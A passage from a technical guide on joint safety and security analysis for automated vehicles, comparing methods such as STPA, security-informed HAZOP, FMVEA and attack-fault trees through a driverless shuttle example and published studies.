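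They then did a safety analysis. A HARA gave them 4 hazards. To find the causes, they used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that looks for unsafe interactions between components as well as for broken parts. This gave them 21 loss scenarios, which are descriptions of how a hazard could come about. For each loss scenario they recorded which component sends which message to which other component, and what is wrong with the message. From such a record, the threats follow by fixed rules:

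| Step | Result for one loss scenario |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car keeps the wrong distance from other objects (S3, E4, C3, so ASIL D) |
| Loss scenario | The planning software sends an erroneous trajectory to the control software, which then brakes too weakly to avoid a collision |
| Assets | The planning and control software, the trajectory message, and the computer on which the software runs |
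| Property to protect | Integrity, because the failure mode is "erroneous" |
| Threat types | Tampering with the software or the computer; spoofing the message |

If the failure mode were "loss", the property to protect would be availability. The researchers leave out confidentiality because they assume that an information leak does not by itself cause a safety hazard. The threat types come from STRIDE, a widely used classification that sorts threats into six kinds by the property they violate.

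The researchers automated the last step, finding the attack paths, with a tool called LAUFEN. It models two kinds of attacker. An outsider starts at one of the vehicle's public interfaces, such as a camera, the satellite positioning receiver or the Bluetooth connection. An insider is already inside the vehicle's software and can alter messages between components, unless the messages are protected by cryptography. LAUFEN follows the connections in the vehicle model from the attacker's starting point and lists each route to a safety-critical message. It found 152 paths for the outsider and 94 for the insider in a little over a second.

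The 246 attack paths are routes that the model permits, not a record of real attacks. The researchers deliberately kept every path without rating its feasibility. Many are near-duplicates. For example, 21 start at the front left camera and share the same first two connections. By the researchers' count, defences at two points in the network would address 62 of the outsider's paths. Digital signatures on messages would in principle address all 94 of the insider's paths, although checking them slows the software.

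The study's most useful result may be four groups of attack paths for which the researchers knew of no published account. They had picked out 14 groups for closer attention, and the other ten matched attacks already described in the literature. Two of the four, one for an outsider and one for an insider, concerned traffic lights. Apollo can get the state of a light from its cameras or from a message sent by the roadside equipment, and in its code the message overrides the cameras. A false message could therefore send the car through a red light. The researchers suggest comparing the two sources and warning the driver or moving to a safe state when they differ.

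Dantas and colleagues claim that their method is complete relative to the safety analysis, meaning that it links every loss scenario of every hazard to a damage scenario and a threat scenario. A reviewer can check this by looking for loss scenarios with no links. This guarantee is useful, but it does not cover loss scenarios that the safety team did not think of. The list of paths also depends on the vehicle model and the attacker model. If the researchers overlooked a connection when they read the code, LAUFEN could not find a path through it. They also concentrated on attacks that falsify messages rather than block them. On the shuttle, an analysis with the same focus could miss an attacker interrupting the remote link.

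The study compared its results with published attacks but not with a manual threat analysis. It therefore shows that the derivation can be automated on a realistic system, but not how many of the paths an experienced team would have missed.

### Joining a fault tree to an attack tree

Many safety teams already record the causes of a hazard in a fault tree. The hazard is at the top, and the events that lead to it are below, connected by gates. An AND gate requires all the events below it to happen, and an OR gate requires at least one. An attack tree has the same structure, with an attacker's goal at the top and the steps towards it below.

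*Combination of Safety and Security Analysis*, by Steiner and Liggesmeyer, describes how to add attacks to a fault tree. The analysts work up the tree from the bottom and ask of each event whether someone could also cause it deliberately. If so, they replace the event with an OR gate whose inputs are the original fault and the attack. They can then expand the attack into a tree of its own. If they add no attack to an event, they must record why. The analysts need to know how data flows through the system and where the system connects to the outside, since those connections are the most likely targets.

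Here is a small joined tree for H1. It leaves out failures of the brakes themselves. F marks a fault and A an attack.

- H1: the shuttle fails to brake for a person in its path. This takes **both** of the following:
  - The main software does not command braking, for **any one** of these reasons:
    - F1: the perception software misses the person.
    - A1: someone falsifies the list of road users sent to the planner.
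    - A3: a tampered update alters the software on all the computers.
  - The collision monitor does not trigger, for **any one** of these reasons:
    - F2: the monitor's computer fails.
    - A2: someone disables the monitor.
    - A3: the same tampered update.

A cut set is a set of events that together cause the hazard. It is minimal if removing any event from it would prevent the hazard. Before the analysts added the attacks, this tree had one minimal cut set, F1 with F2. Now it has five:

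| Minimal cut set | Kind |
|---|---|
| F1 and F2 | Faults only |
| F1 and A2 | Mixed |
| A1 and F2 | Mixed |
| A1 and A2 | Attacks only |
| A3 | Attack only |

Nigam and colleagues point out that a security team can treat causing all the events in a minimal cut set as an attacker's goal. The shortest set deserves attention first. The tampered update (A3) appears under both branches, so it causes H1 on its own. It also contradicts claim 1.1.2 of the shuttle's safety case, that the monitor and the main software will not fail from the same cause.

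A mixed cut set needs both a fault and an attack. In the cut set of F1 and A2, for example, someone has disabled the monitor, but the shuttle drives normally until the perception software misses a person whom the monitor would have caught. Steiner and Liggesmeyer observe that a mixed cut set can be no more probable than the faults in it, so a rare fault limits the danger from even an easy attack.

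That limit can be less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose F1 and F2 each have the earlier example's hourly chance of 1 in 100,000, so that independent faults coincide once in 10 billion hours. A fleet of 100 shuttles, each running ten hours a day, would take about 27,000 years to drive that many hours. If an attacker has disabled the monitor on every shuttle, only the first fault is needed, and the fleet can expect one about every 100 days. The limit also assumes that the attacker cannot cause the fault. Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*, a survey of 14 ways to model safety and security together, add that the limit is not specific to attacks, since any event is less likely to cause harm if other unlikely events must happen too.

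Steiner and Liggesmeyer's example was a cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead, using measurements that the other car sends by radio. They found 68 minimal cut sets with two events, of which 26 contained only faults, 12 only attacks and 30 one of each. A conventional fault tree would have shown only the 26 without attacks. The car checks the distance it receives against its own sensor, so a false distance causes a crash only in combination with something else. But it uses the other car's speed as received, so one false speed value is enough to cause a crash.

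In this method, faults have a probability and attacks have a rating of low, medium or high, because nobody has reliable statistics for attacks. A cut set that contains both faults and attacks therefore has both a probability and a rating, which makes some sets impossible to rank against each other. In the cruise control example, a set with a fault probability of 0.017 and a medium attack rating is not clearly better or worse than one with a fault probability of 0.001 and a high attack rating.

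A cut set is only a prediction about the system, so engineers should be able to test it. Trentinaglia, Fockel and colleagues generate such tests automatically in *From HARA and TARA to Risk-Based Safety and Security Dependency Testing*. In their example, an emergency braking system compares camera and radar data. According to the tree, it will fail to brake only if someone has tampered with the camera data and the radar is faulty at the same time. The tests check in simulation whether a smaller set of events is enough to cause a failure, which would mean that a safety or security mechanism does not work as intended. For the shuttle, engineers could disable the monitor and check that the main software still brakes for a dummy. They could then turn the monitor back on, hide the dummy from the perception software, and check that the monitor still stops the shuttle.

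Drawing large trees by hand is slow, and software can now do part of the work. Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, built a tool that examines a running system, looks up its software in public databases of known vulnerabilities, generates attack trees from the results and attaches them to a fault tree. They tried it on a drone that could fly into a person if its control messages got lost. A safety expert still has to draw the fault tree and mark which events an attack could cause, because the tool attaches attack trees only to marked events. The tool also considers only vulnerabilities that someone has already reported, so the drone may still be insecure even if the tool finds none.

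### What joint models cannot yet express

Half of the 14 models in the survey by Kolb and colleagues combine fault trees with attack trees. The two kinds of tree have similar shapes, but their probabilities are usually calculated differently at OR gates. If two independent faults with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 meet at an OR gate in a fault tree, the chance that at least one happens is 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.28. In an attack tree, analysts usually assume that the attacker picks the more promising option, so the same probabilities give 0.2. An analyst who combines the trees has to decide which rule applies at each OR gate.

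In the simplest models, an attack tree sits below a fault tree, so attacks can cause faults but nothing in the safety part can affect an attack. In real systems, a safety response can help an attacker. Kolb and colleagues mention a burglar who sets off a fire alarm because the alarm releases the locks. Similarly, someone who wants to get at a passenger on the shuttle could interrupt the remote link to trigger a safety stop. The simplest models cannot represent a safety response as a step in an attack.

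Plain combinations of fault and attack trees also cannot show conflicts between safety and security, in which the same design choice prevents one event and causes another. The survey's example is a door that must be unlocked in case of fire and locked against burglars. The shuttle's monitor presents a similar conflict. If engineers make it stop the shuttle more readily, they reduce the risk of H1 but make it easier for someone to cause H2, a sudden stop, with a false obstacle. Five of the 14 models can express these conflicts and the other main kinds of interaction, but only with constructs borrowed from older safety or security models. The survey found no construct designed for these interactions and no new way to measure them.

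Timing and circumstances are also difficult to represent. Pekaric and colleagues acknowledge that the trees they use cannot represent the system's state, and they generate a new tree whenever the drone's software is reconfigured. Generating new trees would not help much with H2, where the software stays the same and the danger depends on whether the shuttle is on an empty street or in the middle of a junction. Some of the surveyed models include states, but their diagrams are more complicated.

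How well the models work at full scale is also unknown. Kolb and colleagues found no large case study, and the biggest attack-fault tree they list has 24 gates. Later research has filled some of the gaps. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (2024) presents a fast algorithm for calculating trade-offs between safety and security, so analysts need not merge them into one number. *Querying Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025) covers trees that also contain defences and provides a language for querying them.

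For now, a joined tree is a good way to show how attacks and faults combine to cause one hazard, but it can't be relied on to settle a conflict between two hazards.

### When to start from hazards

The method works best when the safety team has finished its HARA and the vehicle resembles others whose hazards are well understood. It also suits a security team with limited time, because it shows which threats could injure someone. When a safety case needs an argument about one hazard, such as claim 1.1 for H1, this is the natural way to find the attacks that the argument must address.

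Before they start, the analysts need:

- **The safety goals and their ratings**, with the driving situations and assumptions behind them.
- **The causes of each hazard**, as loss scenarios or a fault tree. Each cause should identify the component or message involved and what goes wrong with it.
- **An up-to-date model of the system**, including external connections and the computer on which each program runs. If the shuttle's model left out the update channel, the analysts could easily miss A3.
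- **A list of safety mechanisms**, because attackers can target them. In the airbag example from Nigam and colleagues, an attacker who blocks the voter can keep the airbag from inflating in a crash.
- **A description of the attackers to consider.** Dantas, Nigam and Ruess (2020), in *Security Engineering for ISO 21434*, note that attackers with different intentions and abilities give rise to different threat scenarios.

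The search can be automated only if software can read these inputs, but Nigam and colleagues complain that safety assessments are often Word documents.

Even with perfect inputs, the analysts find only attacks that lead to hazards already on the list. The shuttle's security team could trace every attack that could cause H1, H2 or H3 and never consider an attacker opening the doors while the shuttle is moving at 40 km/h, because none of those hazards involves the doors. A check that every safety goal has linked threats would still pass.

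A hazard analysis can also list a hazard but link it to the wrong harm. In the Apollo study, the researchers considered what would happen if the planning software received a false route. They thought that if a fault caused this, it might be easy to control and rate only ASIL A or B. But an attacker who chooses the route can also abduct the passengers, a kind of harm that a HARA doesn't cover.

Starting from hazards is therefore a poor choice as the only method for a new kind of vehicle or service, where the hazard list is most likely to have gaps. The shuttle has no driver, and someone in a control room can influence where it goes, so its team also needs to start from attacks and work out what hazards they could create.

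## Starting from attacks and finding hazards not yet listed

To find a hazard like the opening doors, analysts have to work in the other direction. They pick a part of the system, suppose that someone controls or blocks it, and work out what the vehicle would do. They check the hazard list only after that. If an entry already covers the result, they record a trace link to it; otherwise, they add a hazard.

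An analyst who tries to imagine attacks is likely to think of the famous ones. In the published methods, the analyst therefore works through an inventory of the system item by item: the data flows in a security-informed HAZOP, the components in FMVEA and the control actions in STPA. According to guidance from the University of York, HAZOP and STPA are the two hazard analysis techniques that developers of autonomous driving most commonly use.

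### A guideword review with an attacker in it

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a series of meetings in which a team goes through a diagram of a system and asks how each part could deviate from what its designers intended. Chemical engineers devised it for chemical plants in the early 1970s. As *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) explains, the team divides the system into nodes, each with a function, and marks what flows between them. It then combines guidewords, such as "no", with the attributes of each node or flow. In a chemical plant, "no" applied to the flow in a pipe gives "no flow", though most of the flows in a vehicle are data.

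One data flow in the shuttle is the approval that a person in the control room sends to the planner. Here, "no" means the approval never arrives, "unintended" means the planner receives an approval that nobody sent, and "too late" means the approval arrives after the traffic has changed. For each deviation, the team writes down the possible causes, the hazard, the existing protection and any recommendations.

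The Centre for Assuring Autonomy describes how to make a HAZOP security-informed by adding security guidewords and having security experts join the safety engineers. The causes the team considers then include malicious acts as well as faults and mistakes. This can change how seriously the team takes a deviation. For example, a network fault delays approvals at random, and most late approvals do no harm, but an attacker who can hold an approval back can release it when a lorry is coming.

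A report from the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, *Adapting Traditional Hazards Analysis Methods to Address Cyber Risks* (Wright, Everett and colleagues, 2025), suggests guidewords such as "unauthorized command", "data corruption" and "loss of view" (operators can no longer see what the system is doing). It also advises defining the intended content of every information flow, since a team can recognise corrupted data only if it knows what the data should be.

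The team needs safety and security experts, people who know how the system behaves on the road, and an architecture diagram that shows the data flows. The team produces a table of deviations, some of which may lead to hazards that are not yet on the hazard list.

HAZOP has well-known weaknesses even without an attacker. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns that the number of combinations can explode, that a vague system boundary makes the results questionable, and that success depends greatly on the analysts. A diagram with 30 data flows and eight guidewords gives 240 deviations. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) points out that the standard guidewords also lack terms for an automated vehicle's tasks, so the team has to adapt them first. Wright and colleagues add that HAZOP treats each failure as a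 separate event, whereas an attacker can cause several at once. Inviting a security expert does not solve this unless the team also looks at combinations of rows.

### The TIGARS trial

The experimental vehicle that an attacker could stop in the middle of a junction was a modified Yamaha golf cart, intended as a taxi on private land. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, describe the security-informed HAZOP that the TIGARS research project carried out on it. The project team concentrated on three interfaces around the machine-learning components, such as the object detector, because these components are more complex than traditional vehicle parts. The team assumed a sophisticated attacker with expert knowledge of the cart.

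One row of their table starts from the camera's data flow and the guideword "no action", meaning that no image arrives. The causes are hardware failure or lens tampering. The analysts listed the hazard as "spurious safety stopping" because they judged that a cart that makes emergency stops too often is dangerous. They recommended automatically checking that the camera feed is alive and that the image is good enough. The second check matters more against tampering, because a camera with a covered lens may still send images.

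In laboratory tests, the same cart sometimes judged an object at a fixed, safe distance to be too close and sent a brake instruction. After a single brake instruction, it could not accelerate again until it had stopped completely, so one wrong measurement, accidental or deliberate, was enough to cause this hazard. The testers proposed that the cart should react only after several brake signals in a row. That would reduce spurious stops but also delay necessary ones, the same conflict as between the shuttle's H1 and H2.

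Bloomfield and colleagues concluded that attacks could pose credible threats to the machine-learning components if an attacker could modify the components' inputs or outputs. They expect commercial vehicles to be better protected, since the cart was a research vehicle not built to automotive standards. The trial shows that the method is practical, but its benefit over an ordinary HAZOP is unclear because they do not report how many hazards it found or how many of those an ordinary HAZOP would have missed.

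### The seven steps around the review

Before a HAZOP can start, someone has to decide where the system ends and which attackers to consider. BSI's *Connected automotive ecosystems* (PAS 11281, 2018), a British code of practice for the car industry, warns that security concerns can change where the system boundary lies, which systems affect safety, who has a stake in the result and whether design assumptions hold. It calls for a risk assessment that covers at least technical attacks, deception of people, supply chain interference and physical attacks. The assessment should also cover attackers who harm people only by accident, for example with ransomware.

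Bloomfield and colleagues, whose firm Adelard developed the code, set out the risk assessment in seven steps:

1. **Establish the context and scope.** Describe the system, its services and its surroundings, and identify the stakeholders and the decisions that the assessment will support.
2. **Configure the assessment.** Collect existing analyses, such as the safety case. Define the possible attackers, the threat scenarios and the criteria for judging risk.
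3. **Analyse policy interactions.** Look for conflicts between safety requirements and security policies, resolve them and record the decisions.
4. **Do a preliminary risk analysis.** Go through the architecture to find hazards, their causes and consequences, weaknesses and existing controls. The HAZOP belongs here.
5. **Identify specific attack scenarios,** concentrating on large consequences and on differences from the existing system.
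6. **Do a focused risk analysis.** Rank the scenarios by the capabilities that an attacker would need and by the possible consequences.
7. **Finalise the assessment.** Review the layers of defence, check how far the result depends on uncertain assumptions, and add controls where necessary.

The process needs more people than a HAZOP does, because the first three steps involve managers and outside stakeholders. It produces a ranked set of attack scenarios and a list of controls. Its weak point is that steps 5 and 6 narrow the analysis, so a hazard that looks minor in step 4 may get no further attention. The TIGARS team tried only step 4, so the trial is not evidence that the whole process works. The team expects industry to find the code challenging and says that more people need training, because many decisions depend on expert judgement.

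An annex to BSI's code states that security issues typically change the likelihood of existing hazards rather than create new ones, and that they can make plausible some hazards that engineers had dismissed as incredible. Hänninen and colleagues, however, found new hazards "quite easily" in their trial on mining vehicles.

Part of this disagreement is about wording. If a list contains the entry "the vehicle does something dangerous", no attack can add to it. The more specific the entries are, the more often an attack will reveal a hazard that isn't on the list. For a safety case, it matters little whether the team dismissed a hazard or never listed it, because the safety case contains no argument about it either way. BSI's point suggests that the minutes of the original hazard analysis are an easy place to start. Wright and colleagues note that analysts often discard scenarios that need several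 independent events, because such a coincidence is very unlikely. An attacker may be able to arrange the coincidence, so the security team should read the list of discarded scenarios.

### FMVEA: component by component

Failure mode, vulnerabilities and effects analysis (FMVEA) extends failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list the ways each component can fail and trace the effects. Torkildson, Li and colleagues (2018) describe the procedure in *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat*. The analysts draw a diagram of the components and the data that pass between them. For each component, they list failure modes (ways it could fail) and threat modes (ways someone could misuse it), taking the threat modes from the six STRIDE categories. They then record the effect of each mode on the system and rate its severity. For an attack,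 they also estimate the likelihood from how exposed the system is and what kind of attacker it would require.

One failure mode of the shuttle's collision monitor is that its computer stops responding, and one threat mode is that someone tampers with its software. Either could leave the shuttle without a working monitor, but tampering could also make the monitor force emergency stops.

FMVEA needs only a list of components and their connections to start, and it produces a table that ranks failures and attacks together. Cioroaica, Kar and Sorokos, in *Comparison of Safety and Security analysis techniques*, consider it suitable for any team, even one without special expertise in the application. SESAME, a research project on teams of robots, uses a related idea in its *Safety-Security Co-Engineering Framework* (2022). Its modelling language defines a security violation as a kind of failure,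 so analysts can enter one wherever they could enter a failure, for instance as the cause of a hazard.

The drawback of going through components one at a time is that nobody has to look at the whole system. Cioroaica and colleagues warn that analysts may list weaknesses for every component and still miss critical threats to the overall system. Torkildson and colleagues add that a team can fill in the safety and security columns independently and so overlook how the two interact. The University of York's guidance also describes FMEA itself as not particularly effective for autonomous driving, mainly because of the number and variety of situations on the road. For the shuttle's false approval, an FMVEA would probably list a forged message on the remote link, but the analysts would have to think about oncoming traffic to see why that message is dangerous.

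### STPA: unsafe control actions

STPA, which the Apollo researchers used to find the causes of known hazards, can also find new hazards. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) lists its four steps.

First, the analysts define the losses they want to prevent, such as a death, and the hazards that could lead to them. Second, they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what and what feedback each controller receives. The diagram can include people, so the shuttle's includes the control room. Third, they go through every control action and ask when it would be unsafe. Torkildson and colleagues asked what would happen if a command was given, was not given, came too early or too late, or had too large or too small a value. "Approve a way round the van" is unsafe if a car is coming the other way and harmless if the road is empty,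 so the analysts have to state the circumstances, which they would not have to do if they were only listing broken parts.

In the fourth step, analysts work out loss scenarios. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) divides these into reasons a controller might issue an unsafe command and reasons the system might not carry out a correct one.

STPA-Sec, an extension by Young and Leveson, adds attacks to these reasons. Analysts look for what in the system's structure would allow a threat to cause a loss, rather than starting from a list of threats. Later researchers added guidewords for the fourth step, such as tampered feedback, a manipulated control algorithm and deliberate congestion of a feedback path. According to *UniSTPA* (2025), researchers have applied an enhanced version to battery management in hybrid vehicles.

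STPA produces a list of unsafe control actions with their causes, but no risk ratings. The team needs application experts, security experts and people who understand control loops. Wright and colleagues consider the method particularly valuable early in design, before detailed drawings exist. They also find that it lacks explicit guidance on malicious adversaries, so analysts may assume that the safety controls will work as intended.

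Torkildson and colleagues noticed two more gaps when they used the method. The version they followed examines one control action at a time, but a boat avoiding a collision may have to turn and slow down together. They therefore treated the speed command as one of the circumstances in which the steering command is given. They also warn that the method can miss weaknesses that do not show up in the control variables, such as badly encrypted data.

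The scope of an analysis can also leave a gap. *An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (2020) examines in-vehicle diagnostic and software update systems, but assumes that they work properly unless someone interferes, and leaves out development errors and random hardware failures. With that scope, the shuttle's team would consider a malicious update but not one with an honest mistake, even if both had the same result.

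### How the methods compare

Torkildson and colleagues tried three methods on the ReVolt, a three-metre model of a planned autonomous ship. At the time, people still operated the model remotely. The team used FMVEA first, then STPA with STPA-Sec, and finally CHASSIS, which examines how people could misuse each function of a system.

FMVEA mostly found hazards from single components, such as a lost connection. STPA found more hazards that arise between components or people, such as launching the boat when the dock has not given permission because other ships are leaving. CHASSIS found hazards in the order of operations, such as an operator starting work before completing the safety and security procedures.

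The recorded times add up to 55 hours for FMVEA, 105 for STPA and 82.5 for CHASSIS. These figures make FMVEA look quicker than it is, because the researchers applied it only to the boat's main computer. The STPA total also includes 23 hours spent on mitigations, an activity missing from the FMVEA record. But the researchers knew the boat better when they applied the second and third methods, which may have saved time and helped them find more hazards. They say STPA and CHASSIS can help find more hazards than FMVEA, but they give no counts.

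Cioroaica and colleagues compared FMVEA, CHASSIS, STPA-Sec and a fourth method, SAHARA, on a platoon of vehicles in which the leader receives a speed limit from the roadside and passes it on. They reached similar conclusions about effort, citing the boat study by Torkildson and colleagues for the figures. Torkildson and colleagues expect STPA to be fairly repeatable, but Cioroaica and colleagues expect STPA-Sec results to vary more between teams than those of any other method they tried. Neither study had a second team repeat an analysis. Torkildson and colleagues may be more confident because they worked systematically through combinations of control variables.

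Wright and colleagues compared six hazard analysis methods with the twelve principles of cyber-informed engineering, an approach their laboratory promotes. STPA covered seven of the principles, while HAZOP and FMEA each covered five. These scores measure agreement with the laboratory's approach, not the number of hazards found. None of the six methods covered supply chain security, which is a serious gap for any vehicle that receives software from outside.

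The evidence is therefore thin. It supports the view that the methods find different kinds of hazard, but not a ranking.

### Running both analyses on a neural network

A workflow from April 2026 runs the HARA and the TARA side by side. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, applied it to the neural networks that interpret a vehicle's camera images. They started from five known limitations of such networks:

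- They can fail in situations that were missing from their training data.
- They need a lot of computing power, so they may respond late.
- Engineers cannot easily explain their decisions.
- They can confidently report impossible things, such as a pedestrian floating in the air.
- Small changes to an image, including deliberate ones, can mislead them.

The workflow has six steps. In the first three, the analysts define the system once for both analyses, examine what it does and which assets an attacker could target, and identify hazards and threat scenarios. In the fourth and fifth, they rate the hazards and threats by the usual HARA and TARA criteria. In the sixth, they set safety goals and decide how to treat each security risk.

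Of nine threat scenarios, the researchers rated five as high risk, three as medium and one as low. All five high-risk scenarios involved unfamiliar situations or misleading inputs. The impossible reports are the best argument for running both analyses. The researchers considered the reports' effect on safety relatively low but the security risk higher, because an attacker could supply misleading inputs without triggering the usual safety responses. A team that did only a HARA might have given these reports little attention.

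The researchers acknowledge that these ratings are their own judgement, and the ratings don't consistently assume that the vehicle has a driver. They rated the controllability of impossible reports C2 because a driver might regain control, but that of misleading inputs C3 because a highly automated vehicle has no driver. In the shuttle, which has no driver, both would be C3, so a false obstacle would deserve more attention than it gets in their table. They also did not test whether the joint workflow finds anything that separate analyses would miss.

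The study covered only cameras. The researchers excluded three assets that they considered not directly affected by the five limitations, including the pipeline for updating and training the network. That is reasonable in a study of neural networks, but if the shuttle's team used the same scope for a whole vehicle, they would leave out the update service.

### One pass on the shuttle's update service

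The shuttle's safety and security teams meet to review the update service with a security-informed HAZOP. The data flow is the package of software and maps that the service sends to every shuttle. Four of the rows are:

| Guideword | Deviation | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | The update never arrives | Poor reception | Someone blocks it | The shuttle drives with an old map and may leave its lane (H3) |
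| Unintended | The shuttle installs software that nobody approved | A mix-up between versions | Someone alters the package | The main software and the monitor may both miss a pedestrian (H1) |
| Too early | Installation begins in traffic | A scheduling error | Someone changes the schedule | The computers restart and the shuttle stops suddenly (H2) |
| More | The whole fleet installs a faulty update at once | Staff release it without a trial | Someone sends an altered package to every shuttle | No shuttle can drive (no matching hazard) |

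The last row does not match H2, which is a sudden stop with traffic close behind, because in this case every shuttle might stop gently and harm nobody on board. The danger comes afterwards, when none of them will restart. An ambulance can usually get round one stationary shuttle or wait for staff to move it, but if every shuttle on the loop is stuck, several narrow streets are blocked at once and there are too few staff to clear them. The delay could kill a patient at home who has never been near a shuttle.

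The teams add a new hazard:

| Hazard | Situation | Safety goal |
|---|---|---|
| H4: the whole fleet is immobilised at once | Shuttles block streets that emergency vehicles need | Prevent any single cause from immobilising the fleet, and keep a way to clear the road |

They leave H4 without an ASIL for now, because the HARA ratings describe one vehicle in one driving situation.

The original analysis missed H4 because it considered how the functions of a single shuttle could fail, and a single shuttle that will not start is a nuisance. Shuttles that all install the same update can break down together, but anyone who treated breakdowns as independent would also have thought a fleet-wide breakdown extremely unlikely. BSI's code recognises this kind of systemic failure, in which a common vulnerability causes hazardous situations in a whole class of systems. It also mentions the loss of road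 capacity when an organisation's products fail widely.

Once H4 is on the list, the teams can work backwards to its causes, as with any other hazard. They soon find that interrupting the remote link would also stop every shuttle. The shuttles could move again when the link returned, but a faulty update might leave them unable to start.

The causes also need different protection. Sending each update to two or three shuttles first would catch most honest mistakes, but someone who controlled the update service could skip that stage. Making it possible for staff or firefighters to push a disabled shuttle aside would help whatever the cause. The teams might have found H4 sooner if they had invited the ambulance and fire services, which have a stake in the fleet as a whole, though not in the brakes of a single shuttle.

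### Choosing a method

The choice depends mostly on what the team already has:

- **Only a concept.** Use STPA, because it can begin before there is a detailed design. Include the people and services outside the vehicle in the control structure. For the shuttle, that means the control room and the update service.
- **An architecture diagram and a mixed team.** Use a security-informed HAZOP. If there are too many data flows, begin with those that enter the vehicle from outside and those that can make it move or stop.
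- **A parts list and little time.** Use FMVEA, then hold a separate meeting about attacks that affect several components or several vehicles.
- **No agreement on the scope or the attackers.** Work through the first three of the seven steps before choosing any of these methods.

Torkildson and colleagues also suggest combining methods, using STPA or CHASSIS to find hazards and then FMVEA to compare the risks of some of them. They consider none of the three methods sufficient for a system that keeps learning in service, which would also need continuous verification.

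Whichever method the team chooses, the team should also consider what would happen if the same event affected every vehicle at once, which a single-vehicle analysis leaves out. The team should also repeat the analysis. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend a review at regular intervals during operation and whenever a safety-related component changes or new information about threats or vulnerabilities appears.

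No method can guarantee that the list is complete, but the team can record which data flows, components or control actions it reviewed, which guidewords it used, and what kind of attacker it assumed. If that record were used as evidence for claim 1.2 of the shuttle's safety case, a reviewer could see from it that nobody had yet examined the doors.

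## The record that links hazards to threats

The shuttle's two teams now have a list of four hazards, a list of threats and a table from their joint review of the update service. The interface record has one entry for each trace link between a threat and a hazard. It has no single standard form, so companies have to design their own or piece the information together from other documents.

### What an entry contains

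An entry that reads only "threat 7, hazard H1" shows that someone saw a connection, but not what the connection was or whether it still holds. A useful entry has these fields:

| Field | Content | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard or failure condition | Its name and severity | The security team cannot tell which threats could kill someone |
| Threat scenario | What the attacker changes and what follows | The safety team cannot judge whether the hazard really matches |
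| Affected function | The function through which the attack causes the hazard | The teams may have different parts of the vehicle in mind |
| Monitor relied on | The component that should catch the problem | Nobody asks whether the attacker can also reach the monitor |
| Independence claim relied on | Its number in the safety case | An attack can disprove the claim without the safety team noticing |
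| Assumption | Whatever must be true for the entry to hold | The entry outlives the facts behind it |
| Owners | One named person in each team | Nobody answers questions about the entry |
| Evidence | Tests, analyses or reviews | The link is only an opinion |
| Version | The hazard list, threat list and software that the owners checked | The entry may describe an older vehicle |
| Status | Open, agreed, justified as empty or out of date | Readers mistake a draft for a decision |

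The entry needs two owners because the safety and security professions assign responsibility differently. Johnson's doctoral thesis, *Assuring Safety and Security* (2020), describes a workshop with 12 safety and security inspectors from Britain's nuclear regulator. They said safety cases tend to have clear owners, whereas the person who carries out a security plan is often not the one who wrote it.

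The fields for the monitor and the independence claim are easy to leave out because neither is a hazard or a threat. They matter because an attack that defeats a monitor may cause no visible problem until something else fails. The entry only identifies the claim that an attack could undermine, and testing whether that claim holds under attack is a separate task.

The record also needs restricted access. *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* warns that a transparent safety argument can show attackers a system's weaknesses. The shuttle's record therefore describes what an attack changes and what harm follows, but gives only a reference number for the attack path. The security team keeps the path itself in a separate file.

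### Four entries for the shuttle

The teams begin with one entry for each hazard. They use job titles here, but a real record would have names.

| Field | H1 | H2 | H3 | H4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Failure to brake for a road user (S3, ASIL D) | A sudden stop in a dangerous place (S2, ASIL C) | Leaving the mapped lane (S3, ASIL D) | The whole fleet immobilised at once (not yet rated) |
| Threat scenario | Someone alters an update, and the main software and the monitor both miss a pedestrian | Someone makes the lidar register an obstacle that is not there | Someone blocks map updates, and the shuttle follows an old road layout | Someone sends an altered update to every shuttle, and none of them can drive |
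| Affected function | Braking for road users | Emergency stop | Lane keeping | Driving, on every shuttle |
| Monitor relied on | Collision monitor | None: the monitor itself triggers the stop | None: nothing checks the age of the map | None: nothing can restart the shuttles |
| Independence claim | 1.1.2: the monitor and the main software will not fail from the same cause | None | None | Shuttles break down independently (not yet in the safety case) |
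| Assumption | The shuttle installs only approved software | Any collision will come from behind | Staff notice a missing update before the road changes | Staff can push a disabled shuttle aside |
| Safety owner | Braking engineer | Braking engineer | Navigation engineer | Fleet operations manager |
| Security owner | Update engineer | Sensor engineer | Update engineer | Update engineer |
| Evidence | Review of shared parts, covering accidental causes only | Track tests without false obstacles | None yet | None yet |
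| Version | Hazards 2, threats 5, software 4.1 | Hazards 2, threats 5, software 4.1 | Hazards 2, threats 5, software 4.1 | Hazards 3, threats 5, software 4.1 |
| Status | Open: the update could defeat claim 1.1.2 | Open | Open | Open |

All four entries are open, which is normal for a new record. The teams wrote "none" and a reason instead of leaving blanks. In H3, this revealed that the shuttle would drive on an old map indefinitely. In H4, it revealed that the teams had been relying on an independence claim nobody had written down.

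One entry per hazard is not enough. H1 also needs separate entries for someone falsifying the list of road users and for someone disabling the monitor, because these attacks require different defences and have different owners.

### Documents that already hold part of the record

In road vehicles, the information is usually divided between the HARA and the TARA, and the TARA is often split across several tables. In the headlamp example from Marques and colleagues, one table lists the assets and damage scenarios, another adds the threat scenarios, and a third contains the attack paths. The damage scenario is the natural place for a hazard number because it already describes harm to road users.

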